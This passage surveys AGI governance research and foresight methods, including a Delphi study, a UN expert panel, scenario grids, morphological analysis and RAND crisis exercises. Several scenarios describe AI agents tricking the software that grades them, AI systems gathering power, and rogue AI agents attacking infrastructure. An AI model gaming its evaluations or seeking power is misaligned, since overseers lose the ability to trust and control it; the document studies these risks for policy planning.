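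Two others, which require an AGI to identify itself as AI and to label its output as coming from an AGI, are nearly the same, yet the first got 74 percent and the second 60. If a change of wording and position can make that much difference, small gaps in the ranking mean very little. The large gaps are more informative, and they show that the panel preferred simple limits on the machine itself to permanent monitoring, which some participants thought would invade privacy or be impossible to enforce.

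Participants' scores reflected more than how much they liked a proposal. One participant liked UN governance software but gave it only a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave a 10 to watching for early signs of superintelligence, partly because a high score would encourage people to discuss it. The 1964 automation panel had rated effectiveness, desirability and probability separately, which would have avoided some of this confusion. A proposal could also be popular without being sound. Sixty percent of the panel gave a 9 or 10 to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov invented them as a plot device and repeatedly made fun of their failures.

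The three lowest-rated requirements reappear in the 2024 report's summary of recommendations, next to the highest-rated ones and without their scores. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the requirement for an off-switch had more than twice as much strong support as the one for compassionate AGI.

The panel also judged how effective five models of global governance would be. Between 179 and 190 people rated each one.

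| Model | Very high or high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs uses narrow AIs to carry out the rules and report back | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency leads, and other international bodies handle some functions | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| AGI emerges from many developers and nobody owns it, like the internet | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips go into a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for all treaty members | 42% | 23% | 36% |
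| A UN AI agency has one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

These percentages come from the published counts. The project gives 51 and 47 percent for the top two models because it added rounded figures.

No model had the support of a clear majority of participants. They disagreed most about the supervised chip centres, and critics argued that AGI would soon run on ordinary computers. The score for AGI without an owner is hard to interpret because several participants expected it to happen whatever governments did, so their ratings may have been predictions rather than approval.

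The results for the UN agency are more awkward for the study. Four of the six lists were about what such an agency should do or how it should certify national licences for AGI. Participants had to design the agency before they were asked whether it would work, and fewer than half then rated it as effective.

### Five scenarios to 2035

Glenn's original plan for the third phase was to test several governance models in detailed scenarios. Five people each wrote a scenario: Goertzel; Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's representative on AI at UNESCO; David Wood, founder of London Futurists; the futurist José Cordeiro; and Glenn himself. The project had written AI scenarios before, for its Work/Technology 2050 study, but the new ones were specifically about governing AGI. They range from success to failure, and Di Berardo gives the main idea of each.

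In "Humanity Gets Lucky", countries cooperate early. In "ASI Awakens", development is decentralised, as in the model of an AGI that nobody owns. In "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", institutions adapt and bring AIs into the system of rights, an issue on which Goertzel and Domingos disagreed. In "UN AGI Governance", the United Nations leads a multilevel system of rules, roughly as the Delphi questionnaire had proposed. "Too Little, Too Late" describes institutions failing throughout the system.

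A single author can make a scenario coherent where a committee often can't. The author has to decide who acts, in what order and why, which exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a list of requirements. For example, the Delphi panel could rate an off-switch highly without saying who would press it. A novelist or scenario writer has to choose that person, and might then notice that they work for the company that would lose money from the shutdown. Reviewers can also check whether the steps follow from each other.

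But one person's story does not show whether experts agree or how probable the outcome is. It also tends to reflect what the author already believes. Goertzel, for instance, has spent years building decentralised AI and arguing for it, so he probably finds some developments more plausible than Wood or Todorova would.

The five scenarios are also hard to use as a test of governance because they differ in author as well as institutions. If the world does well under the UN and badly under another arrangement, the reason could be the arrangement or a more optimistic writer. A better test would put every governance model through the same crises, such as a secret military project or a government that leaves the treaty. The retired OECD specialist recommended something similar in the first phase.

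### The argument from initial conditions

The study rests on an argument that Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, made to the United Nations. It has three premises:

1. The initial conditions of AGI determine whether the superintelligence that develops from it will benefit humanity.
2. Governments can set good initial conditions by international agreement, with a global system to enforce them.
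3. They must do this before AGI arrives, because they may not get another chance.

He uses "initial conditions" to mean roughly the values, rules and safeguards in place when an AGI starts to operate. If all three premises are true, governments should begin negotiating now. The answers The Millennium Project collected from AI leaders include objections to each premise, and some replies.

The claim that initial conditions determine what follows is in tension with the study's own definition of AGI, because a system that can edit its own code might remove its rules. Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist behind Wolfram Alpha, doubted that initial conditions are enough to predict with certainty what a model will do. One possible reply is that a system choosing how to rewrite itself must use the goals it already has, so an AGI that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. Russell thought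 developers should have to prove that an AI's safety properties will survive as it changes, and that governments should restrict the permitted kinds of AI if this is too difficult.

Glenn's argument could also rest on a weaker premise that is easier to defend. In the Delphi report, his team wrote only that the handling of AGI "is likely to shape" the transition to superintelligence. Some influence over a superintelligence would still be well worth having, but on this premise even an excellent treaty might not prevent disaster.

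Goertzel mainly objected to the idea that governments can set the conditions by agreement. He expected countries to sign treaties and ignore them, because AGI needs only computers and will need fewer as methods improve. Bengio replied in effect that rivals can cooperate when they fear something worse, as the nuclear powers did when they signed treaties during the Cold War. Russell suggested regulating the hardware so that chips run only code that has a safety certificate.

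The difficulty of enforcement depends heavily on how much computing power AGI requires. If only a handful of companies can afford it, inspectors know which companies to check. The retired OECD specialist, who wanted very strict control, conceded that if developers could reach AGI at a scale not much beyond GPT-4's, governments would have to police a very large number of them. Engineers also have to know how to build what the treaty demands, so enforcement alone would not be enough. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, wrote that values which exist only in laws, and not in an AI's architecture, are as useful as "painting happy faces on the outer skin of a killer drone".

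One objection to requiring all this first is that nobody can write good rules for a machine that does not exist. One Delphi participant thought no global model would work until AGI was mature and people understood how it fails. The usual answer is that waiting for accidents makes sense only if people survive them. The retired OECD specialist argued that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause extinction, which would leave no chance to learn from failure. Hinton, whose position was somewhere in between, wanted developers to run many small experiments while they build AGI, before it gets out of control. He agreed with Glenn about acting early, but expected developers rather than diplomats to discover the right conditions.

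The deadline has become less clear since 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a May 2026 presentation for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, Glenn (2026) acknowledged that some people think AGI is already here. He divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people in diverse cognitive tasks. Middle AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself, which he thought could happen in two to five years. Later AGI turns into superintelligence. The middle stage corresponds to what his team called simply "AGI" in 2023. The new division is reasonable, since self-improvement is the point after which mistakes would be hardest to correct. His estimate would leave governments very little time to agree on a treaty.

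### Who took part, and the missing question about dates

The Millennium Project recruited the panel for its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) through its national branches, its other contacts and an open invitation. The study invited everyone studying or working on the future of AGI governance. People who consider AGI a fantasy, or its regulation pointless, had little reason to answer the questionnaire. About 39 percent of the participants came from Europe and 22 percent from North America, but only 3 percent from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76 percent were men.

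The first phase had drawn similar criticism. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, presented its results to a discussion group at the Finland Futures Research Centre. Participants complained that the interviewees were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the United States or China, and wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently. They also wanted the answers analysed by background.

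That analysis would have been even more useful for the Delphi. Its panel included Russell, academics, consultants, government officials and two science fiction writers. Glenn's team chose a broad group because writing global rules requires lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as engineers. This is a good reason for questions such as whether AGIs should be allowed to impersonate people, but it is less convincing for partly technical ones, such as whether software inside an AGI could audit it continuously. The published results do not show whether the AI specialists agreed with the rest of the panel.

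Four members of the AGI team, Glenn, Gordon, Cordeiro and Zhouying Jin, are also listed as Delphi participants. Four people among 225 cannot have changed the ratings much, but a study that organisers describe as an assessment by outside experts would be better without them. The questionnaire also named SingularityNET, the company Goertzel runs, as an example of development without an owner, and one of the company's editors was on the AGI team.

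The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for the first phase. The institute was campaigning at the time for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and two people associated with it, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, argued for the pause in their answers. The team also published strong attacks on regulation, so there is no sign that the funders excluded their opponents. Any influence is more likely to have come through the questions, which are mostly about how to govern AGI and seldom about whether to govern it.

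Unlike the 1964 study, the Delphi included no questions about when anything would happen. Glenn's team wanted material for laws and treaties, such as what a ministry should put in a licence. On timing, they noted only that many experts thought AGI could exist in three to five years. This choice is defensible because, if a treaty takes a long time to negotiate, even a modest chance of early AGI is a reason to start negotiating.

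But what governments should negotiate depends on timing. Heinonen and Pättikangas reported that AGI might be ten to twenty years away and that a treaty could take longer. If so, a treaty would come too late to set the initial conditions, and governments would do better to concentrate on national laws or a deal between the United States and China. The Delphi ratings cannot help with that decision. Unlike forecasts, they also cannot be checked later, because no future event will show that an off-switch deserved a 9 rather than a 6.

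Wood did ask about dates in a separate online survey, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, which drew on the study's early findings. Participants chose the date by which they thought AGI would be 50 percent likely to exist. The options included 3, 7, 15, 30 and 50 years, with nothing between 50 years and "beyond 2200", so someone who expected AGI in 2120 had no suitable answer. One participant suggested also asking for 20 percent and 80 percent dates, which would have shown how uncertain people were.

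### From the study to the United Nations

The study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on his blog, dw2 (2025), Wood explained that the council consists of the assembly's former presidents and compared it to the British House of Lords. Unlike the Lords, the council can only advise.

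Glenn's panel had eight other members, who served in a personal capacity. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had been among the 55 AI leaders, and Todorova belonged to the Millennium Project's AGI team. The others included Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and José Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute. Some of the members were eminent, but the panel shared too many people with the study for its report to count as independent confirmation.

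The panel published the report in May 2025. Its definition of AGI is broader than the study's and close to the usual one, since a system need not edit its own code to qualify (The Millennium Project, 2025). The panel warned of irreversible loss of human control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, and threats to human existence. It also warned that humanity could miss the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, if AGI is managed badly.

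The panel's main recommendation was a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI. The session would consider a global observatory to give early warnings, an international system for certifying AGI as safe, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency. This was a more cautious approach to the agency than in the Delphi questionnaire, where the agency's existence was assumed.

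A year later, member states had not taken up the main proposal, a special session. Glenn still listed it in his May 2026 presentation as something for them to request. Di Berardo reported that in October the project's deputy director, Ibon Zugasti, was still urging policymakers to consider the convention, the certification system and the agency.

The United Nations has meanwhile created an international scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio. Governments had already agreed to set up the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so it did not result from Glenn's report. The panel has a working group on misalignment and related safety problems but none on AGI. According to a message from Bengio that Glenn quoted, most of its members worry more about present harms, inequality, human rights and concentrated power. Bengio expected them to mention deception by AI systems but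 not the loss of control that might follow. He said the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry.

This resistance is unsurprising. A speaker at a United Nations meeting praised the scientific panel as a way to separate evidence from speculation and to help poorer countries take part in AI governance. Researchers can already document discrimination by an AI system or unequal access to it, but they can still only argue that people could lose control of AGI.

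Glenn's remaining proposals are meant to work without general agreement. One is a "Committee of the Willing", in which interested countries would carry out the feasibility study without waiting for the rest. Another would have the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, write a model law for licensing AGI. A parliament could adopt such a law on its own, but it would not bind developers in countries that did not adopt it.

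## How foresight teams build AGI scenarios

The Millennium Project asked five people to write one scenario each, so readers could not easily tell whether a bad outcome resulted from the institutions in the scenario or from the writer's pessimism. Many foresight teams avoid this problem by deciding how their scenarios will differ before anyone writes them. They cross two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, to get four futures, or they combine more uncertainties and discard the combinations that make no sense. Others use role-play, in which people respond to a crisis as it unfolds. All these methods require judgement, and critics often call the results arbitrary.

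### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest method begins with a question and a date, such as how people will live with AI in 2040. The team lists the forces that could affect the answer. Those that are fairly predictable, like the ageing of the population, stay the same in every scenario. From the rest, the team picks two that are very important and very uncertain. It gives each of them two opposite outcomes, combines them in a two-by-two grid, and writes a story for each of the four cells.

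In November 2023 the futurist Jamais Cascio used this method in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina. His first uncertainty was whether people can see the role AI plays in their daily lives and, ideally, choose whether to use it. The second was whether an AI can recognise that an instruction would violate the law or human rights, and refuse it.

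| | AI can say no | AI cannot say no |
|---|---|---|
| People can say no | "Careful Choices": institutions are open and respect human rights. Cascio considers this the healthiest future. If AGI exists, it is probably becoming a partner to people. | "AI as Infrastructure": AI resembles today's corporations, which are influential but mostly subject to human decisions, including bad ones. AGI is unlikely. |
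| People cannot say no | "Angel on the King's Shoulder": the rulers of a benevolent dictatorship use AI as an ethical guide. AGI would be on its way to becoming humanity's caretaker. | "And Then It Got Worse": AI does whatever its operators ask, and most people barely notice it. Cascio thought this was close to the real 2020s. AGI would probably become resentful. |

An author who uses a grid has to fill all four cells, including those that people who worry about AI rarely imagine, such as a world in which the public has no say but the machines restrain the government. Cascio suggested that this arrangement might suit a climate emergency, when desperate leaders could easily make decisions with bad long-term consequences.

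Scenario authors use their judgement mainly in choosing the uncertainties. Cascio took the idea of refusal from American military training, which teaches service members to refuse illegal orders. A trade unionist might have asked who owns the AI, or a general whether the United States or China is ahead, and either question would have led to four quite different scenarios. AGI itself is not one of Cascio's uncertainties, because he thought a fairly simple system could learn to recognise an illegal order. His grid is therefore of little use to somebody deciding what to do if AGI comes early.

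The grid also reduces matters of degree to yes or no. Chatbots already refused some requests in 2023, and a person who can avoid a chatbot may be unable to avoid the software that assesses her loan application. The two uncertainties are also not entirely independent. Cascio doubted that companies would build in refusal without legal pressure, and thought such pressure would probably require some terrible event. A public that understands AI and has choices about it is more likely to apply that pressure, so the two scenarios with one "yes" and one "no" may be less likely than the others.

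Practitioners usually reply that the grid is meant to start a discussion, not to map every possible future. They can also try several pairs of uncertainties and keep the pair that gives their clients the hardest decisions. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it means a different client could get different scenarios.

### Morphological analysis

A team that wants to consider more than two uncertainties can use morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s to search for new technical designs. The team lists the main uncertainties and the values each could take. It then writes down every combination, rules out the inconsistent ones, and builds scenarios from the rest.

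Suppose a team chooses three uncertainties about AGI. Progress could plateau, stay steady or become explosive. Control of the technology could be central or dispersed, and oversight could be national or international. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The team then decides that explosive progress is incompatible with dispersed control, because the first developer whose AI can improve itself would quickly outpace the others.

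| Pace | Control | National oversight | International oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Central | 1 | 2 |
| Plateau | Dispersed | 3 | 4 |
| Steady | Central | 5 | 6 |
| Steady | Dispersed | 7 | 8 |
| Explosive | Central | 9 | 10 |
| Explosive | Dispersed | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Ten combinations remain, which is still a lot of stories to write or read. The team might merge the four plateaus into one scenario, reasoning that oversight and control matter less if AI stops improving. That would leave seven.

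Both decisions are judgment calls rather than matters of logic. The team ruled out the last row because of a theory about how AI progress works, and someone with a different theory would keep it. For example, several developers could make explosive progress at once if spies steal the leading system or its engineers change jobs. Merging the plateaus is also debatable, since a government might care a lot about who controls AI that never gets better than today's.

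Defenders of the method usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that the team's decisions are at least visible. A critic can restore the last row and write the missing scenarios, whereas nobody can inspect the futures that a novelist considered and rejected. This defense works only if the team publishes its uncertainties and its reasons for each exclusion.

### The Centre for Future Generations study

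Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of scenarios for AI policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025 and published the study in July 2025. They chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two uncertainties. The British government also used this method for a set of AI scenarios for 2030.

The researchers first looked at earlier work, including Shell's energy scenarios and "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They then listed 25 developments that could change a major decision, for example by redirecting billions in investment or reshaping an international agreement. To cut the list to a manageable number, they looked for developments that were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped a global recession and an invasion of Taiwan as too far "upstream", meaning that these would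 affect AI mainly by changing something else on the list. They dropped job losses as too far "downstream", because these would depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, though a labour ministry might have kept them.

Nine yes-or-no questions remained.

| Question | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Are AI agents economically useful? | They reliably plan and complete well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps, of the kind common in low- to average-paid jobs |
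| Can AI automate AI research? | AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster |
| Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse? | Safeguards in closed AI models and biological design tools prevent, for example, an attack that kills over a million people |
| Is there scalable alignment? | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
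| Is the American lead narrow? | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Is there a clear front-runner? | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Are there powerful open-weight models? | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Are the United States and China in an escalating race? | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI |
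| Is there an international safety agreement? | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development |

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers examined small groups of answers instead of 512 complete worlds, which saves a great deal of work, since ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the total. They described four exclusions:

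- AI cannot automate research and alignment is unsolved. They thought alignment mattered less if AI remained relatively weak.
- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, but no international agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. The researchers considered this plausible but less useful to policymakers than a future with misuse.
- The United States and China race each other although AI cannot automate research. They thought AI would not become urgent enough for national security.

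Applying all four leaves 210 combinations. The researchers grouped these into about ten stories, asking each time whether a different answer to one question would change the story enough to matter to a policymaker. They say they did not aim for a fixed number but wanted no more than ten. They therefore selected the stories mostly by judging which differences were important, and relatively little by consistency.

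Only the exclusion about the front-runner removes something close to a contradiction. If the best American developer is less than a year ahead of China's, no American developer can be a year ahead of everyone. But in explaining this exclusion, the researchers define a narrow lead as *at least* a year, which would make the combination possible. The exclusion about open-weight models contains a similar mistake. The researchers meant to drop futures in which these models do no great harm, but the code they printed combines open-weight models with failed guardrails, which is closer to the future they wanted to keep. The mistakes are probably in the write-up, because the finished scenarios include the misuse of an open-weight model. They still weaken the study's defence against arbitrariness, since readers cannot repeat the selection from the published rules.

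The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Main development | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow but useful applications | "A Bright Winter": cheap AI spreads widely and people have time to adapt | "Decentralised Mayhem": hackers exploit a powerful open-weight model |
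| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable AI agents that still need human oversight | "The Agent Economy": digital workers bring growth but leave labour and ethics behind | "Silicon Blackmail": even governments cannot challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident interrupts rapid progress | "Licensed Utopia": AI advances slowly under control | "Unstable Pause": competition starts again |
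| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival projects | "Hot War": an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the world economy | The rival powers settle into a long standoff |
| Take-off | AI speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent | "Loss of Control": AI systems try to gather power for themselves | Many developers around the world share in the progress |

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In early 2027 the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than any public one, and the scenario splits into two endings. In "A Bright Winter" the run fails, investors pull out, and society gets used to the AI it already has. In "Decentralised Mayhem" it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months outsiders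 have removed its safeguards. AI progress and investment did not stall in 2026 as they do in this scenario, but the danger of outsiders removing a powerful model's safeguards does not depend on a stall.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a method that handles many uncertainties, but in *Advanced AI* they sorted the finished scenarios by just two, the speed of progress and how far one actor dominates development. They concede that each scenario's position on these axes is approximate. Sorting the scenarios this way makes them easier to remember, but a reader who sees only the summary could reasonably think that the team had built them from those two uncertainties.

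The study's scenarios also include numbers. In Plateau, for example, the largest AI training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 in Take-off. The researchers chose these figures to fit the stories, so the figures make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence that any of them is likely. The researchers considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to think about all of them.

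Outside experts commented on the drafts, mainly in November 2024. The first version of Arms Race led straight to acute conflict, but some experts thought the two countries might act more cautiously, so the researchers added the standoff. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, they added the Take-off ending that has many developers. That ending is close to the combination of explosive progress and dispersed control that the small example above ruled out.

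The expert group could have been more independent. The study reports 20 experts but names 18, including three of the centre's own senior fellows. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, also took part, and the researchers used that project's estimates of computing power. No one in the group worked directly for an AI company, which limited commercial influence but also excluded the people who knew most about unreleased systems.

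The researchers acknowledge that their group lacked some perspectives and that a few experts who had agreed to help could not take part fully. They also note that the scenarios leave out most day-to-day disruption and most effects on particular industries. AI changed so quickly that the team had to add recent events without another structured round of comments. They present the study as a record of how they worked and doubt that other teams could simply copy their method.

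For a 2023 article in *Futures*, Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey asked experts from the public and private sectors to rate possible features of advanced AI by likelihood and impact. The experts were less certain about a single very powerful AI agent than about a world with many interacting systems. They were particularly concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence.

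Ratings like these replace some of the scenario builder's judgement with that of a larger group and can help a team decide which features deserve a scenario, but they do not give the probability of a whole scenario. If experts consider each of two features 60 percent likely, the probability of both could be from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how the two are related. Experts would also have to rate combinations of features, and nine features produce far too many combinations to rate.

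### Scenarios of society

The Centre for Future Generations treated recessions and public anger mainly as things that speed up or slow down AI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) think the state of society deserves more attention. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, they argue that a team should build one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society that will use it, and then combine them.

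They base this on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and offered the patent to the British War Office, which turned it down. Chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, in the last weeks of World War II, and a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union followed.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science behind the atomic bomb had been ready in the early 1930s. The weapon would have been the same, but it would have appeared during the Great Depression, while Hitler was rearming Germany and Japan was trying to expand in Asia. Short, devastating nuclear wars might have followed, or fear of the bomb might have prevented the Second World War. They don't claim to know which, and conclude only that nobody could have worked out the bomb's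 effects from physics alone.

To apply this to AI, a team first writes several scenarios of a setting, which can be anything from a small organisation to the whole world. It separately writes scenarios of how AI could develop. It then "injects" each AI scenario into each scenario of the setting and asks what people there would do with the technology.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen apply this to two imagined universities, one that strongly encourages research across disciplines and one that does not. Both have software that finds related research without anyone having labelled it. At the first university, the software could connect researchers who work on the same problem but use different words for it. At the second, people would probably ignore most of its suggestions. The software would not increase research funding at either university or lead a department to promote people for work outside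 their discipline.

The example supports their point, but AGI is a much harder case. A university can remain recognisably the same after it buys new software, whereas AGI might change the university, its funders and the labour market for its graduates. A scenario of universities in 2045 that leaves out AGI could therefore describe institutions that would no longer exist once AGI is added. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that technology and society shape each other, but their procedure still begins by describing the two separately.

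The bomb also shows that a technology's date can depend on political and economic conditions. The Manhattan Project had a wartime budget, and Virmajoki and Laakkonen note that the war accelerated the work. Few governments would have paid for such a project during the Depression, so a bomb in 1932 may be less plausible than it sounds. The same could be true of some AI scenarios, such as explosive progress during a long economic crisis. Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose checking whether the AI and society scenarios fit together, as well as whether each is plausible. A team that does this has to rule out some pairs, which takes the same kind of judgement as morphological analysis.

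They know that historians often dismiss "what if" questions as speculation. They answer that a careful author can keep a thought experiment under control, and theirs does change little more than one date. They also recommend using several settings, so that the result does not depend on one view of society. A bank and a research institute could each put the same AI scenarios into settings of their own.

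### Role-play

In role-play, players rather than a scenario's author decide how everyone behaves, and they may do things that the author would not have thought of. Avin (2024) came to favour role-play after comparing ways of exploring AI's future in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*.

He found weaknesses in all of them. Novelists and film-makers have the most freedom, but they need to entertain people, and they prefer robots to less visible kinds of AI. Specialists write carefully argued books, but their predictions have mostly been poor, and when they disagree, readers may be unable to reach a conclusion. Surveys show what experts believe but not why. Trends in data are hard to extend if progress jumps or starts to speed up further progress.

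Avin argued role-play can combine the strengths of these methods. Experts' findings and data provide a realistic starting point, and the players work out together what might follow. The players can include officials and members of the public as well as AI researchers. He thought too few realistic games of this kind existed. That conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop extremely powerful AI.

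Avin also saw problems with role-play. Gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail the discussion, and much depends on the facilitator and on which experts attend. He compared the methods' features but did not test whether people make better decisions after playing. His case is plausible, particularly when several parties react to each other, but it is not yet strong evidence that role-play works better than reading a good scenario.

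### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has since run many role-plays about AGI. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. The designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to make all the rules in advance. They want to find out what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared.

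*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how an exercise works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In the first turn, an expert describes the crisis and the players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Finally, they look back at their first recommendations. Analysts later compare notes from several runs to see which questions the players' decisions depended on.

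Six groups played a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, they learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support. The Centre for Future Generations had ruled out a similar scenario, in which the United States and China race before AI can automate research. RAND's designers evidently thought that governments might start racing before such an AI existed, because they expected it.

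Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Sarma and colleagues describe the differences in advice as dramatic.

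This is good evidence that officials can misunderstand each other in a crisis because they define AGI differently, but weaker evidence that a new definition would change anyone's advice. Players brought their own definitions, and someone who already considers China the main threat may prefer a definition that makes AGI sound decisive. RAND could test whether definitions affect advice by giving different groups different definitions.

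In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the story, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it and were spreading around the world. Until then, they found that their best options conflicted, because an attack by China would be an act of war and might call for military action, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. All four groups therefore discussed better ways to identify the source of an attack.

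The designers' judgement clearly affected the results here. They had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it is not surprising that players wanted to know it. Every group also gets the same second turn, whatever it decided in the first. RAND's exercises are therefore better at testing how people respond to a scenario than at producing new ones. If each side's moves affected the others, players would have more influence over the story, but runs would be harder to compare.

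RAND mainly answers the charge of arbitrariness by repeating a scenario with different people. If several groups get stuck on the same question, one forceful player is unlikely to be the reason. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a later scenario about a virus designed with AI. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups, and gave the highest priority to better early warning of outbreaks.

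Repeating a game cannot correct a bias that all the groups share, though. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only 17 were current or former government officials. The designers also adjusted the scenario slightly between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues do not use the runs to estimate how likely such an attack is. Their more practical results include measures that players thought would help no matter who the attacker was, such as stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and plans to isolate compromised data centres.

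## The kinds of future that AGI scenarios describe

Foresight teams build their scenarios in different ways but keep arriving at the same few futures. In some, AI progress stalls or capable AI spreads gradually. In others, machines displace workers, and governments either share out the gains or fail to. Some scenarios describe power gathering in a few firms or states, and some describe states racing each other or fighting. There are also scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and others in which governments steer the transition or slow it down.

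Most scenarios combine several of these types, because the types concern different questions. For example, a scenario can describe both whether progress stalls, which depends mainly on technology, and who gains power, which depends mainly on politics.

### Progress stalls, or AI spreads gradually

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the stall scenario, the best AI systems at the end of the period can do little more than those at the start. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, which got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The scenarios vary little except in the pace of progress, so they cover AI's capabilities in detail but include very little about who owns it.

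Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete using the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In the stall, this length doubles once more and then stops growing. In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30 percent longer, and in the third scenario the current rate continues. By mid-2030, AI would be able to complete software engineering tasks of four hours, two days and 24 days, respectively. In the fourth scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities.

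In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota imagine a future in which capability stalls and AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026. They still expect great upheaval, because companies and governments would keep finding new uses for AI. Some jobs would disappear, others would appear, and criminals would get cheap help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

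Scenario names can also mislead. In "Stalled Progress", a scenario in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, AI improves steadily, but workers lack the skills to use it and the hoped-for prosperity doesn't come.

For AI to spread gradually, it has to become capable of a large share of human work, and people have to adopt it slowly enough to adjust. One example is "Augmented Growth", a scenario in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In it, AI could do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, and unemployment stays stable.

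The office scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can afford the best systems. A high score for security means that AI does what people intend and causes relatively little harm when people misuse it.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
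|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
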